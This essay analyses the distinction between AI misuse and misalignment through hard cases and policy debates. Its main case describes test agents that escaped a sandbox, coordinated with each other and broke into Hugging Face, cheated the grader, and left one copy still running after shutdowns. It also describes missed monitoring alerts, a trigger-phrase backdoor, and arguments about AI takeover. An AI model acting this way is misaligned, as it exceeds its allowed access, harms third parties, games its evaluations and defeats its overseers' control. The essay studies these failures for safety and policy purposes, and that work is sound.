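Some survey answers would fit two categories under the intent test. Shah and colleagues give an example in which a misaligned AI system gets a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own trained parameters. This is both misuse and misalignment, because the person wants to do harm and the system is working against its developer. They recommend using the countermeasures for both.

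### Four hard cases

In the comments on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger imagined someone who tries to become a dictator using AI but fails to align it. Bensinger counted this as an accident. He argued that if you are completely unable to achieve your goal with an AI, it doesn't matter what the goal was, and events will go much as they would in any other accident.

We get the same answer if we apply the intent test to the harm that actually happened. The would-be dictator did not want an AI to rule instead of him, so the takeover is misalignment. But suppose the system arrests his opponents on his orders and escapes a year later. Then the arrests are misuse and the takeover is misalignment, so we have to classify them separately. Bensinger's reasoning also applies only once the system is out of control. Before that, keeping powerful AI away from aspiring dictators would have prevented both harms,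 but it would not stop a well-meaning developer from making the same technical error.

In Byrnes's case, two countries' AI systems obey orders to win a war and together kill everyone. The generals on each side are willing to kill people in the other country and innocent bystanders. Byrnes thought this was neither misuse nor unintended behavior by an AI. By the intent test, any deaths the generals wanted are misuse. But nobody wanted extinction and neither system disobeyed, so the extinction is best described as structural.

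Even "structural risk" does not fit perfectly, because a structural risk is supposed to be one that no single party could have removed, and either country could have saved humanity by surrendering. It is also unclear how obedient the systems were. Krueger replied to Byrnes that intentions are "perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". The generals never specified that anyone should be left alive, but they would have insisted on it if asked. If the systems understood this and fought on, they followed their orders but did something their operators did not intend.

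Grace described an economy in which many companies buy AI systems to plan their business strategy. One owner, Bob, suspects that such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway because his business will struggle without it, much as companies that believe in climate change still buy gasoline vehicles. Eventually the systems use all the resources in the universe to keep many 21st-century businesses nominally successful. Grace concluded that this outcome required both misuse by Bob and misalignment in the AI, and considered it a natural way for an economy to destroy the future rather than an odd corner case.

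The intent test gives a different result for Bob, who foresaw the result but did not seek it. It classes the case as misalignment with a structural cause, since one owner's refusal would have changed very little. This is the hardest of the four verdicts to accept, because Bob is classed with an owner who had no idea what would happen, and it is odd to say that he didn't intend something he expected and paid for. The law makes finer distinctions. It separates harm that people aim at from harm they know will be a side effect, and both from recklessness, negligence and pure accident. The intent test separates only intended harm from the rest, so anyone who wants to assign blame also has to ask what people knew.

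The fourth case is a model that an outsider has corrupted. Suppose a saboteur tampers with a company's model during training, so that it works normally until it reads a certain phrase and then leaks its users' passwords. This fits the definition of misalignment, because the developer and the operators did not intend the leak, and also the definition of misuse, because the saboteur did intend it and used the system to do it. The classification depends on whether the saboteur counts as one of the people who built the system. Counting the saboteur seems reasonable, since he or she decided part of what the model would do, and it makes the case misuse. But until the company's engineers find evidence of tampering, they can't tell whether somebody planted the behavior or their own training produced it.

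### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company assumed misuse, as most people would have. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to an "attacker" and says the company did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggests it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a downloadable one without restrictions. The company had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

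Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. According to its first statement, OpenAI (2026), the models had been taking an internal test that prompts them to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of their ability, so it ran them without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In each task, an agent had to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer.

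Staff had asked the models to hack, but only inside the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead they contacted one another, got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI called these "dangerous actions that no human directed".

OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but other evidence supports it. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the user had asked it to exploit the test's target, "not external HF" (Hugging Face). It paused, then went ahead when another agent sent it the word "GO". Some agents refused to take part, and one called what the others were doing "clearly unethical". OpenAI chose which excerpts to publish, so they don't show how common such doubts were. Clement Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the victim, also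 told reporters that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record, a security news site.

The breach was misalignment by the intent test. At least some of the agents noticed that they were outside their task and carried on. Gyges called hacking into the wrong things "a reasonable mistake", but Shah and colleagues describe misalignment as a system acting knowingly, and the agents' behavior fits that description better than their description of a mistake.

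Nobody benefited from the break-in, not even in test scores. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had then reinforced it. Russell had warned in 2019 that developers would reward behavior they didn't want, as OpenAI did here.

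### "Rogue AI" and poor supervision

Many headlines blamed the models. One example is the Associated Press's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on their test and did not use the word "rogue". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked whether we had lost control, and its summary line was "OpenAI technology has a mind of its own".

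Experts disagreed about the word "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who said of the agent, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behavior far beyond what OpenAI intended, rather than malicious goals. He pointed out that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Both were right, because Woodward was describing the agents' goal, which was to pass the test they had been given, and Hobbhahn was describing their means, which nobody had authorized.

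Other people blamed OpenAI's supervision. Gyges wrote that what exists is not rogue AI but AI that someone forgot to turn off or wasn't watching. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, provide the best support for this view, a timeline that they put together from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- On May 26, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the internet without permission and did not shut anything down.
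- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On July 5, another alert revealed that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI took partial precautions and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.
- From July 10 to 13, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face.
- On July 29, after two rounds of shutdowns, OpenAI found a last copy of the model still running.

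OpenAI's account is more favorable to its managers. OpenAI says the people who handled the July 5 incident did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, but admits that some of the early signs should have led to a quicker response. OpenAI was not running its monitors for models' reasoning on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

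The breach had two causes and probably needed both. "Rogue AI" describes why the agents left their task, and "poor supervision" describes why nobody stopped them. OpenAI could have stopped the agents in time if it had been watching properly. The poor supervision would have done no harm that week if all the agents had behaved like the ones that refused.

One of OpenAI's later experiments makes it harder to separate misuse from misalignment. The company measured how often models tried to compromise its infrastructure during the same test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. The agents' behavior therefore depended heavily on a setup that people had chosen, which is good evidence for those who blame the company. But at the lower rate, a company that runs very large numbers of agents might still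 see some break-ins.

Both descriptions can mislead. "Rogue" suggests rebellion, but the agents were trying to score well on a test. "Poor supervision" can suggest that the agents were unremarkable, but unremarkable software, such as a calculator, doesn't need supervision. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said that models had broken out of closed test environments before. The company tried to patch each hole, but the employee thought it was impossible to patch everything "a creative AI can do".

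### The case against the distinction

Krueger objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities. He thought "accident" excused developers, while "misuse" suggested an extremist trying to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants. He expected that somewhat selfish people would accept a bit of existential risk in return for a large personal benefit. He thought most of the existential risk from AI was structural, like climate change, and that reckless use is the default for any technology whose harms fall on others, unless someone regulates it.

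Nguyen and her colleagues apply much the same criticism to the Hugging Face breach. They argue that a model's outputs are simply the result of human decisions, and that investigators who start by asking why the model behaved as it did "risk building the company's defense for it". This is a danger when the Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are investigating the incident. But "the model was misaligned" is a poor defense, because it describes what went wrong and investigators can still ask what managers knew on May 26 and why the tests resumed on July 7.

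Nguyen and her colleagues also go too far when they treat human decisions as the whole explanation. The same staff ran the same test for all the agents, but some agents attacked Hugging Face and others refused. Explaining that difference requires studying the agents.

Richard Ngo made a more technical case in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he had done at OpenAI. He observed that AI safety researchers disagree about how many types of AI risk there are but all include misuse and misalignment, and he suggested dropping the distinction. So far people have used AIs as tools, but he argued that once AIs are agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself. It will then look much like an agent that decided to do the same thing unprompted, with only "the very first bit" different. The breach is a good example, because Hugging Face studied more than 17,000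 recorded events and still mistook OpenAI's test for a criminal's attack.

Ngo also argued that the two risks call for much of the same technical work. Developers need similar tools to monitor users and AIs. A model with a hidden trigger, like the saboteur's, poses nearly the same problem as a deceptive model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity, because certain inputs will radically change how either behaves. When one AI's message leads another to misbehave, this resembles jailbreaking, in which a person gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The agent that put aside its doubts when it read "GO" seems to have been misled in a similar way.

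Ngo thought that who was involved mattered more for governments. Militaries have probably built most of the worst bioweapons, though people usually discuss them as something terrorists might make with freely available AI. If states are the main threat, open models may even be desirable, because they help defenders and the states will have AI anyway. A misaligned system on a lone server in the Bahamas is also a very different problem from one that a major military uses.

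He therefore proposed the term "misaligned coalition" for a group of humans and AIs that tries "to grab power in illegitimate ways", including terrorist groups and lawbreaking corporations. He argued that we usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. He would sort coalitions by size, because people who fear small ones worry about AI spreading too widely, while people who fear large ones worry about a few organizations controlling it.

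This is a useful way to think about power, but it is incomplete. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human partners and were trying to get test answers. They gained a good deal of access along the way, but "an illegitimate grab for power" is a poor description of what they did. Who is in charge also affects how a coalition can be stopped. Arresting a terrorist leader may end the plot if the AI was following the leader's orders, but not if the AI was giving them.

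Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has given companies advice that hardly depends on the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) recommends treating AI models as a company treats powerful employees, because any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, "can make mistakes or be compromised". He advises companies to limit what a model can reach, keep tamper-proof records of what it does, and never let a model be the only check on its own work. He says these controls should be outside the model, where it can't change them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella also wants an authorized person to be able to stop any model in the middle of a task.

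Nadella explicitly sets aside "the hard problem of alignment". He can do this for his purpose because a model that can't open the payroll database can't leak it, whether a hacker has taken over the model or the model has misunderstood its task. His advice would have been useful to OpenAI in July, when the monitors were off.

But the advice assumes that the company is innocent. Nadella's controls protect an organization from its models but do much less to protect other people from the organization. If a secret police force followed all his principles, it would have a well-contained, carefully audited system for hunting dissidents, and only the police could use the emergency brake. Whether the advice is enough therefore depends on whether the operators want the harm, which is the criterion in the intent test.

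### The case for keeping it

Byrnes replied by asking whether Krueger would still object to what people wrote if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with "incident that was not specifically intended & desired" by the people who started the AI. Krueger said he would, because the new phrase still assumed that there was one identifiable AI program to start, which already excludes many risks. He also thought that people who say "accident" often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the result.

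Byrnes agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse are a bad pair of categories for existential risk, because the war in his own example fits neither. He defended a different distinction, between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted. He called this distinction "pretty solid" rather than "rock solid", while Krueger thought it became less solid when examined closely. Byrnes regarded the unclear cases as exceptions, and noted that an AI that seeks power and kills everyone is clearly doing what its designers never wanted.

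The hard cases mostly support Byrnes. In all of them except Grace's example of Bob, we can say who wanted which harm, and the difficulty is choosing one label for a long series of events. If Grace is right that Bob's case is the normal one, Krueger has the stronger argument, and the important questions will be what people knew and what they stood to gain.

The best reason to keep the distinction is that, apart from how capable the systems are, the two risks depend on different facts. The risk of misuse depends on how many people want to do great harm, whether they can get hold of a capable system, and whether society's defenses would stop them. The risk of misalignment depends on how often training produces systems that act against their operators' intentions, and whether the operators would notice in time.

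A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. Each probability assumes that the ones before it have come true:

misuse = capable system × someone harmful gets it × defenses fail = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01

misalignment = capable system × it acts against its operators × oversight fails = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01

Suppose that news of the Hugging Face breach convinces someone that AI systems are more capable than they had thought, and they raise the first number to 0.8. Both risks rise to 0.016. The breach also showed agents acting against their operators' wishes, so they might raise their estimate of the chance of that from 0.1 to 0.3, which brings the risk of misalignment to 0.048. The breach gives them no comparable reason to change their estimate of how many terrorists there are. If developers then vet their customers and halve the chance that someone harmful gets the system,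 the risk of misuse falls to 0.008 and the risk of misalignment stays at 0.048. Someone with only a single figure for "AI risk" could not work out either change.

After the breach, OpenAI locked away the model, suspended some training runs, and began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible. If a criminal customer had been behind the attack, the obvious response would have been to close the account and help the police. Ngo's "very first bit" therefore made a large difference to the remedy, even though Hugging Face could not see it at the time.

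### What to call it

Even people who want to keep the distinction disagree about which words to use. An online post called *Proposal* argues for calling misalignment "accident risk", in the sense of an industrial accident. In an imagined conversation, Bob tells Alice that he worries about existential risk from AI. Alice assumes he means misuse, and makes the same guess twice more as he tries to explain. When Bob says "accident risk" instead, she thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents and asks whether he wants more laboratory testing. The author guesses, using made-up numbers, that the new wording would raise the chance that Alice looks into the subject from about 10 to 30 percent.

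One reader of the post liked the idea but could see why some people in AI safety might not, since "accident" implies that things normally go safely, while with AI a bad outcome may be the default. Another thought the frightening part was the opponent's agency, which sounded more like war. Alice's question about testing shows another weakness, because Bob has to explain that the testing itself could be dangerous, and the Hugging Face breach did happen during a test.

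Krueger suggested that "unintentional" would be better in most cases. "Unintended" usefully leaves open whether anybody was to blame. But it is vague in other ways, since a wrong answer from a chatbot is also unintended, and the word doesn't specify whose intentions count.

"Loss of control" became popular after the breach. Booth wrote that observers considered the breach the first real instance of a "loss-of-control scenario", and OpenAI also used the phrase. It describes a system doing something its operators can't or don't stop. But a company also loses control of a model when thieves steal it, and what the thieves do next is misuse. Some people will also take the phrase to mean that nobody can ever regain control. Nguyen and her colleagues object that there is no evidence that anyone was unable to control OpenAI's agents. They prefer "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of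 safeguards for which a company is accountable.

| Wording | What listeners may assume | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk | A crash or a laboratory leak | Negligence, and a system that makes plans |
| Unintended harm | Nobody wanted it | Whose intentions count |
| Loss of control | Nobody can stop the system | Whether a thief or the system itself is in control |
| Rogue AI | A machine that rebels | The people who set it up |
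| AI model hazard | Faulty equipment and a responsible company | Whether anyone wanted the harm |

The middle column is mostly guesswork, because nobody quoted here tested a wording on listeners. A short label is unlikely to convey both what the system did and what people did, but a full sentence can, such as "OpenAI's agents broke into another company to pass a test, nobody had asked them to, and staff had missed or dismissed several warnings."

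### Merging the risks openly

Ngo and Nadella both treat misuse and misalignment together without equivocating. Ngo tells his audience which two categories he is combining and why, and Nadella mentions that he is leaving alignment aside. Their main recommendations also pass the substitution check. "Monitor what AI agents do" is good advice whether the danger comes from the user or the agent.

Someone could adopt Ngo's term "misaligned coalition" and still confuse misuse with misalignment. If terrorists used an obedient AI to attack a city, they and the AI would form a misaligned coalition. The attack would show that such coalitions are dangerous, but not that an AI is likely to lead one. A person who had heard only the phrase might easily think it showed both, because most people who use the word "misaligned" are talking about the AI.

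The main risk of merging misuse and misalignment under one broad term is that, even if a speaker defines the term carefully, the definition tends to get lost as other people repeat the term. Something similar happened to "AI risk".

OpenAI's account of the breach shows that it isn't hard to discuss both risks without confusing them. After many paragraphs about misaligned agents, OpenAI warns that as similar capabilities spread, other people "may also use them deliberately to carry out attacks". Readers can tell from the words "also" and "deliberately" alone that the subject has changed from misalignment to misuse.

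## What the confusion does to policy

Many AI safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment, as Ngo argued, but some work against only one. A legislator who hears "AI risk" and thinks of terrorists could easily pick several that do nothing about a system that escapes control. The table sorts six common proposals.

| Remedy | Risk it addresses | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to powerful models | Mainly misuse | Fewer malicious people can get the system, but its developer still runs it |
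| Screening of users | Misuse | Checks can catch a suspicious customer, but a respectable one can lose control of a system too |
| Penalties for users | Misuse | The threat of prison deters people who intend harm |
| Alignment tests before release | Misalignment | They look for behavior the developer did not want, and a system that would obey a criminal can pass |
| Monitoring of a developer's own agents | Mainly misalignment | It can catch agents that leave their task, and occasionally an employee who abuses them |
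| Slower development | Both | It gives people more time to prepare defenses and to study alignment |

If a company keeps a model's weights private, fewer criminals can use the model, but a few people keep power over it and might misuse it themselves. Slower development helps only if somebody uses the extra time, and it does nothing about the models criminals have already downloaded.

Donald Trump has relied on penalties. Before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*). The Department of Justice can prosecute a hacker who uses AI, and it can sometimes prosecute a reckless company, which gives other companies a reason to be careful. But prosecution usually comes after the harm, so it is a poor safeguard against a first failure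 that is also a catastrophe.

The break-ins of that summer are a good test of the table. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that they happened during research and testing, before any outside customer had access to the models. Screening or punishing customers would therefore not have prevented them. Even alignment tests before release could have come too late, since the models did the damage while their developers were still testing them. Monitoring was the most directly relevant of the six remedies. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for AI research, which would also apply at this stage.

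### The trade-off between alignment and misuse

A safeguard can also reduce one risk and increase the other, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue many alignment methods do. By "AGI" they mean a system that is better than people at virtually every kind of thinking, and their case has four main premises:

1. Such a system could dominate humanity.
2. If it were misaligned, it would probably have a reason to, because power helps with very different goals.
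3. If it were aligned with a particular group, that group could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. People can't carry out a long, complicated plan with a system they can't control, so catastrophic misuse generally requires at least some alignment.

Other things being equal, better alignment lowers the risk of a takeover by AI and raises the risk of a takeover by people.

Critics have raised two objections to the second premise. The first is that a moderate amount of power is enough for most goals, and seizing more has downsides. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that this depends on the goal. "Have fun tonight" has a natural limit, but "maximize pleasure" does not, and they expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. The second objection is that training may produce a set of habits instead of a single-minded planner. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung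 answer that planning is too useful for an AGI to lack it, and that habits can also include seizing power. They consider the premise credible enough to take seriously, but not established.

Learning from feedback is one technique that can increase misuse. People, or another AI system, rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that score well. Companies generally use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everybody, including someone who wants to build a weapon. Harmlessness training makes misuse harder, but users keep finding ways around it. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", which introduced a version that uses feedback from an AI, acknowledges that the method also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

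The other main example is representation engineering. Researchers find the patterns inside a neural network that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen them, but the same method can also weaken them. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so for most commercial models only the developer or someone who stole the model could use it, but anyone can use it on a model with published weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have a similar worry about corrigibility, a system's acceptance of correction from people. If people can correct a system's bad goals, they can also replace its good goals with bad ones.

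They think the trade-off could be avoided in principle. A system aligned with one company may harm everyone outside it, but aligning the system with the interests of everyone who matters morally would remove that problem. A system could also adopt its operators' present goals and keep them even if the operators changed their minds. It would not follow operators who later decided to become dictators, but it also would not follow them if they changed their goals for good reasons, and it might then become misaligned.

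The first solution, aligning a model with all of humanity, is vulnerable in practice because someone who steals the model can align it with himself using learning from feedback, one of the techniques that would have aligned it with humanity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the size of the trade-off as an empirical question, and they call their own answer speculative.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's fourth premise is convincing, but it supports a weaker conclusion than it may appear to. If nobody can use an unaligned system for anything complicated, alignment increases misuse partly because it makes the system usable at all. No company will sell a powerful system that doesn't follow its customers' instructions, so the practical question is which further techniques to support. They suggest research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behavior stable when someone tries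 to trick it, and on AI control, which aims to limit the damage even if a model works against its developer. Neither has to make the model more likely to follow a user's instructions.

They are more optimistic about rules and institutions. Independent risk assessments, checks on customers and clearer liability might each reduce the risk of misuse or misalignment without increasing the other. A large increase in public funding for alignment research, by contrast, would risk making misuse worse unless the government chose the research with misuse in mind.

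### Racing to keep AI from the wrong people

Fear of misuse can make misalignment more likely if it persuades a developer to race, because a developer in a hurry has less time to find out whether its system will do what anyone wants. Even a well-intentioned developer has a reason to race if it believes that whoever builds AGI first will be able to dominate everyone else, and that its own staff are more responsible than their competitors. Coxon attributed similar reasoning to Anthropic.

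Whether racing to build AGI looks safer can depend on counting both misuse and misalignment, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company and its rival are equally likely to build AGI first. The company puts the chance of catastrophic misuse at 5 percent if it wins and 30 percent if the rival does. Whoever wins has a 5 percent chance of losing control of the system if it worked carefully, or 20 percent if it raced. If only the company races, its chance of winning rises to 80 percent. Suppose also that the two risks are independent.

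| | Risk of misuse alone | Risk of misuse or misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 17.5% | 21.6% |
| Only the company races | 10% | 25.9% |
| Both race | 17.5% | 34% |

A company that considers only misuse will want to race, because it expects racing to reduce the risk of misuse from 17.5 to 10 percent. Once it also considers misalignment, it will see that racing alone makes a catastrophe more likely. The rival may also have a flattering opinion of itself and race for the same reason. If it does, each company again has an even chance of winning, so the first has gained no protection against misuse, and the total risk has risen to 34 percent.

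The result depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing raised the chance of losing control only to 10 percent, the company would do better to race alone. Someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely can therefore defend racing, at least if the rival won't respond. But they can't assume that everyone is safe if the responsible side wins, because good intentions don't prevent misalignment.

Countries also use the argument that "somebody will build it". In a Bloomberg column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) criticizes one version, that if Silicon Valley doesn't build all-powerful systems, someone else will, probably China. In this version, the main danger is who builds the systems. Beijing has seen calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American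 companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace".

Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees recent safety work in China as evidence against the American claim that China makes slowing down impossible. DeepSeek commissioned an outside test of whether one of its models could escape human control, which is a check for misalignment. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of another model, which mainly guards against misuse. These steps are encouraging, but they start from a low level. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 found that only 3.6 percent came with a published safety report from the developer. A safety test also doesn't show that a company would slow down if its American competitors did.

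Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think easing the race would probably reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. Someone who fears only misuse may still oppose a slowdown that applies only to their own side. An agreement that covers both sides answers much of that objection, although each would want to verify that the other was complying.

### "Regulate the uses, not the technology"

This slogan is popular with people who want to protect AI research from regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should write rules for specific uses of AI instead of regulating the technology itself. Under this approach, a hospital regulator would decide how doctors may use AI, and a banking regulator would decide how lenders may use it.

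Rules on use are well suited to preventing misuse. They can forbid a government agency to use face recognition on protesters, or a lender to use a model that discriminates. They also help with ordinary mistakes, because a hospital regulator knows more about medicine than an AI company does. They can also prevent some harm from misalignment, if a regulator refuses to let hospitals use a system that ignores instructions.

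Their weakness is that they usually apply when someone deploys a finished model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not yet a product used in hospitals or banks. A supporter of the slogan could answer that testing a model is also a way of using it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, whom MacCarthy and Beier quote, calls for safeguards against "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors". But if "uses" includes a developer's own experiments, the regulator has to inspect AI laboratories, and the slogan no longer protects research from regulation.

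Whether the slogan is enough depends on how likely misalignment is. Anyone who agrees with LeCun that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed" can reasonably focus on the people who might design or deploy them, but those who disagree also need rules for developers.

Howell (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Howell argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI is as important as managing the risks of the most advanced models, and that the models' developers can't and shouldn't be expected to do it alone. This position leaves room for both kinds of regulation. It also avoids the mistake in the slogan's second half, which treats a good reason to regulate hospitals that use AI as a reason not to regulate the laboratories that develop it.

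### Trump's "bad elements"

On November 19, 2026, Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific countries in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully. The grammar suggests that these "elements" are features of the technology rather than people. But he could have meant that AI helps hackers, acts without permission or eliminates jobs, and each of these problems would have to be managed differently.

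Reporters also disagreed about what he said next. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report, he opposes "any form of robust regulation". In Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026), the word is "globalist" instead of "robust". A president could oppose globalist regulation and still sign a strict American law, but he presumably wouldn't sign one if he opposed robust regulation of any kind.

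Both versions continue with his opposition to "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. Later that day he met Xi, who said that the two countries should make sure AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In English, at least, Trump was using "control" to mean government control of an industry, while Xi meant human control of machines. Someone can consistently oppose the first and want the second, provided that companies will keep their machines under control without being forced to. If MacCarthy and Beier are right that companies haven't done this, governments may need some control over the industry to keep its machines under human control.

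### Which humans are in control?

Taken literally, "human control" of AI addresses misalignment but not misuse, because the phrase doesn't specify who gives the orders or what they order. A terrorist or dictator who gives orders to an obedient system is also a human in control of AI.

China's official account of the September meeting treated the two risks separately. As Stan reports, it proposed that the countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and called in the next sentence for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's summary in November referred to human control and "security risks", which may well include misuse, but did not mention misuse by name.

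Thorbecke offers a reason to believe Beijing's stated concern about losing control of AI. The Communist Party has little incentive to let AI run out of control if that might threaten the party's hold on power. Its latest AI safety framework, released in September, explicitly added the risk of losing control. This makes China a plausible partner in preventing misalignment, but it doesn't reassure people who fear what the party might do with AI that obeys it.

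According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would help stop a system from starting an attack by itself, but it would not stop a general from ordering one. A tired officer who approves a long list of targets without checking them would also count as involved.

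Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was more specific on November 30. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his main principle, that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". It also sets out four guardrails for an international agreement that he wants to call the Manchester Compact. The first, that "AI does what we want" and that people can step in when it goes wrong, addresses misalignment. Part of the fourth, keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", addresses misuse. The other two, openness about risks and checks by independent experts, could help with either.

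Burnham's guardrails cover more than the principle they are supposed to support. A government that adopted only the principle would promise nothing about bad actors. His list might also face the trade-off that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe, which is a reason to adopt the first and fourth guardrails together.

The evidence behind Burnham's warning was mainly about misalignment. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute had written to him that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". But when Burnham turned to safety in Britain, his example was a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he thought AI tools had enabled. The investigation was not finished, but the attack looks like misuse, and better cyber defenses are a sensible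 response. It isn't evidence that AI is escaping human control, though someone who read the announcement quickly might think it was.

Burnham also partly answered the question of which humans should control AI, saying its future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". China's leaders could hardly sign a text with that sentence in it. But both they and the leaders of democracies can sign one about human control, because the phrase doesn't require any of them to give up power or approve of the others. That vagueness is useful if the aim is to get rival governments to cooperate against systems that nobody controls.

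The confusion leaves a gap in policy where governments themselves might misuse AI. A state could fully honor a promise to keep AI under human control while using it to watch its citizens or attack its neighbors. An agreement that covered such misuse would need separate limits on what governments may do with systems they control, and these will be much harder to negotiate. Proponents of a declaration on human control should not present it as if it already contained these limits.

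A broad term is most useful when nobody yet knows the cause of an event. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese ministry the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might assume for the first few days that Washington had ordered it. Officials can report an "AI-related incident" before deciding whether anyone intended it.
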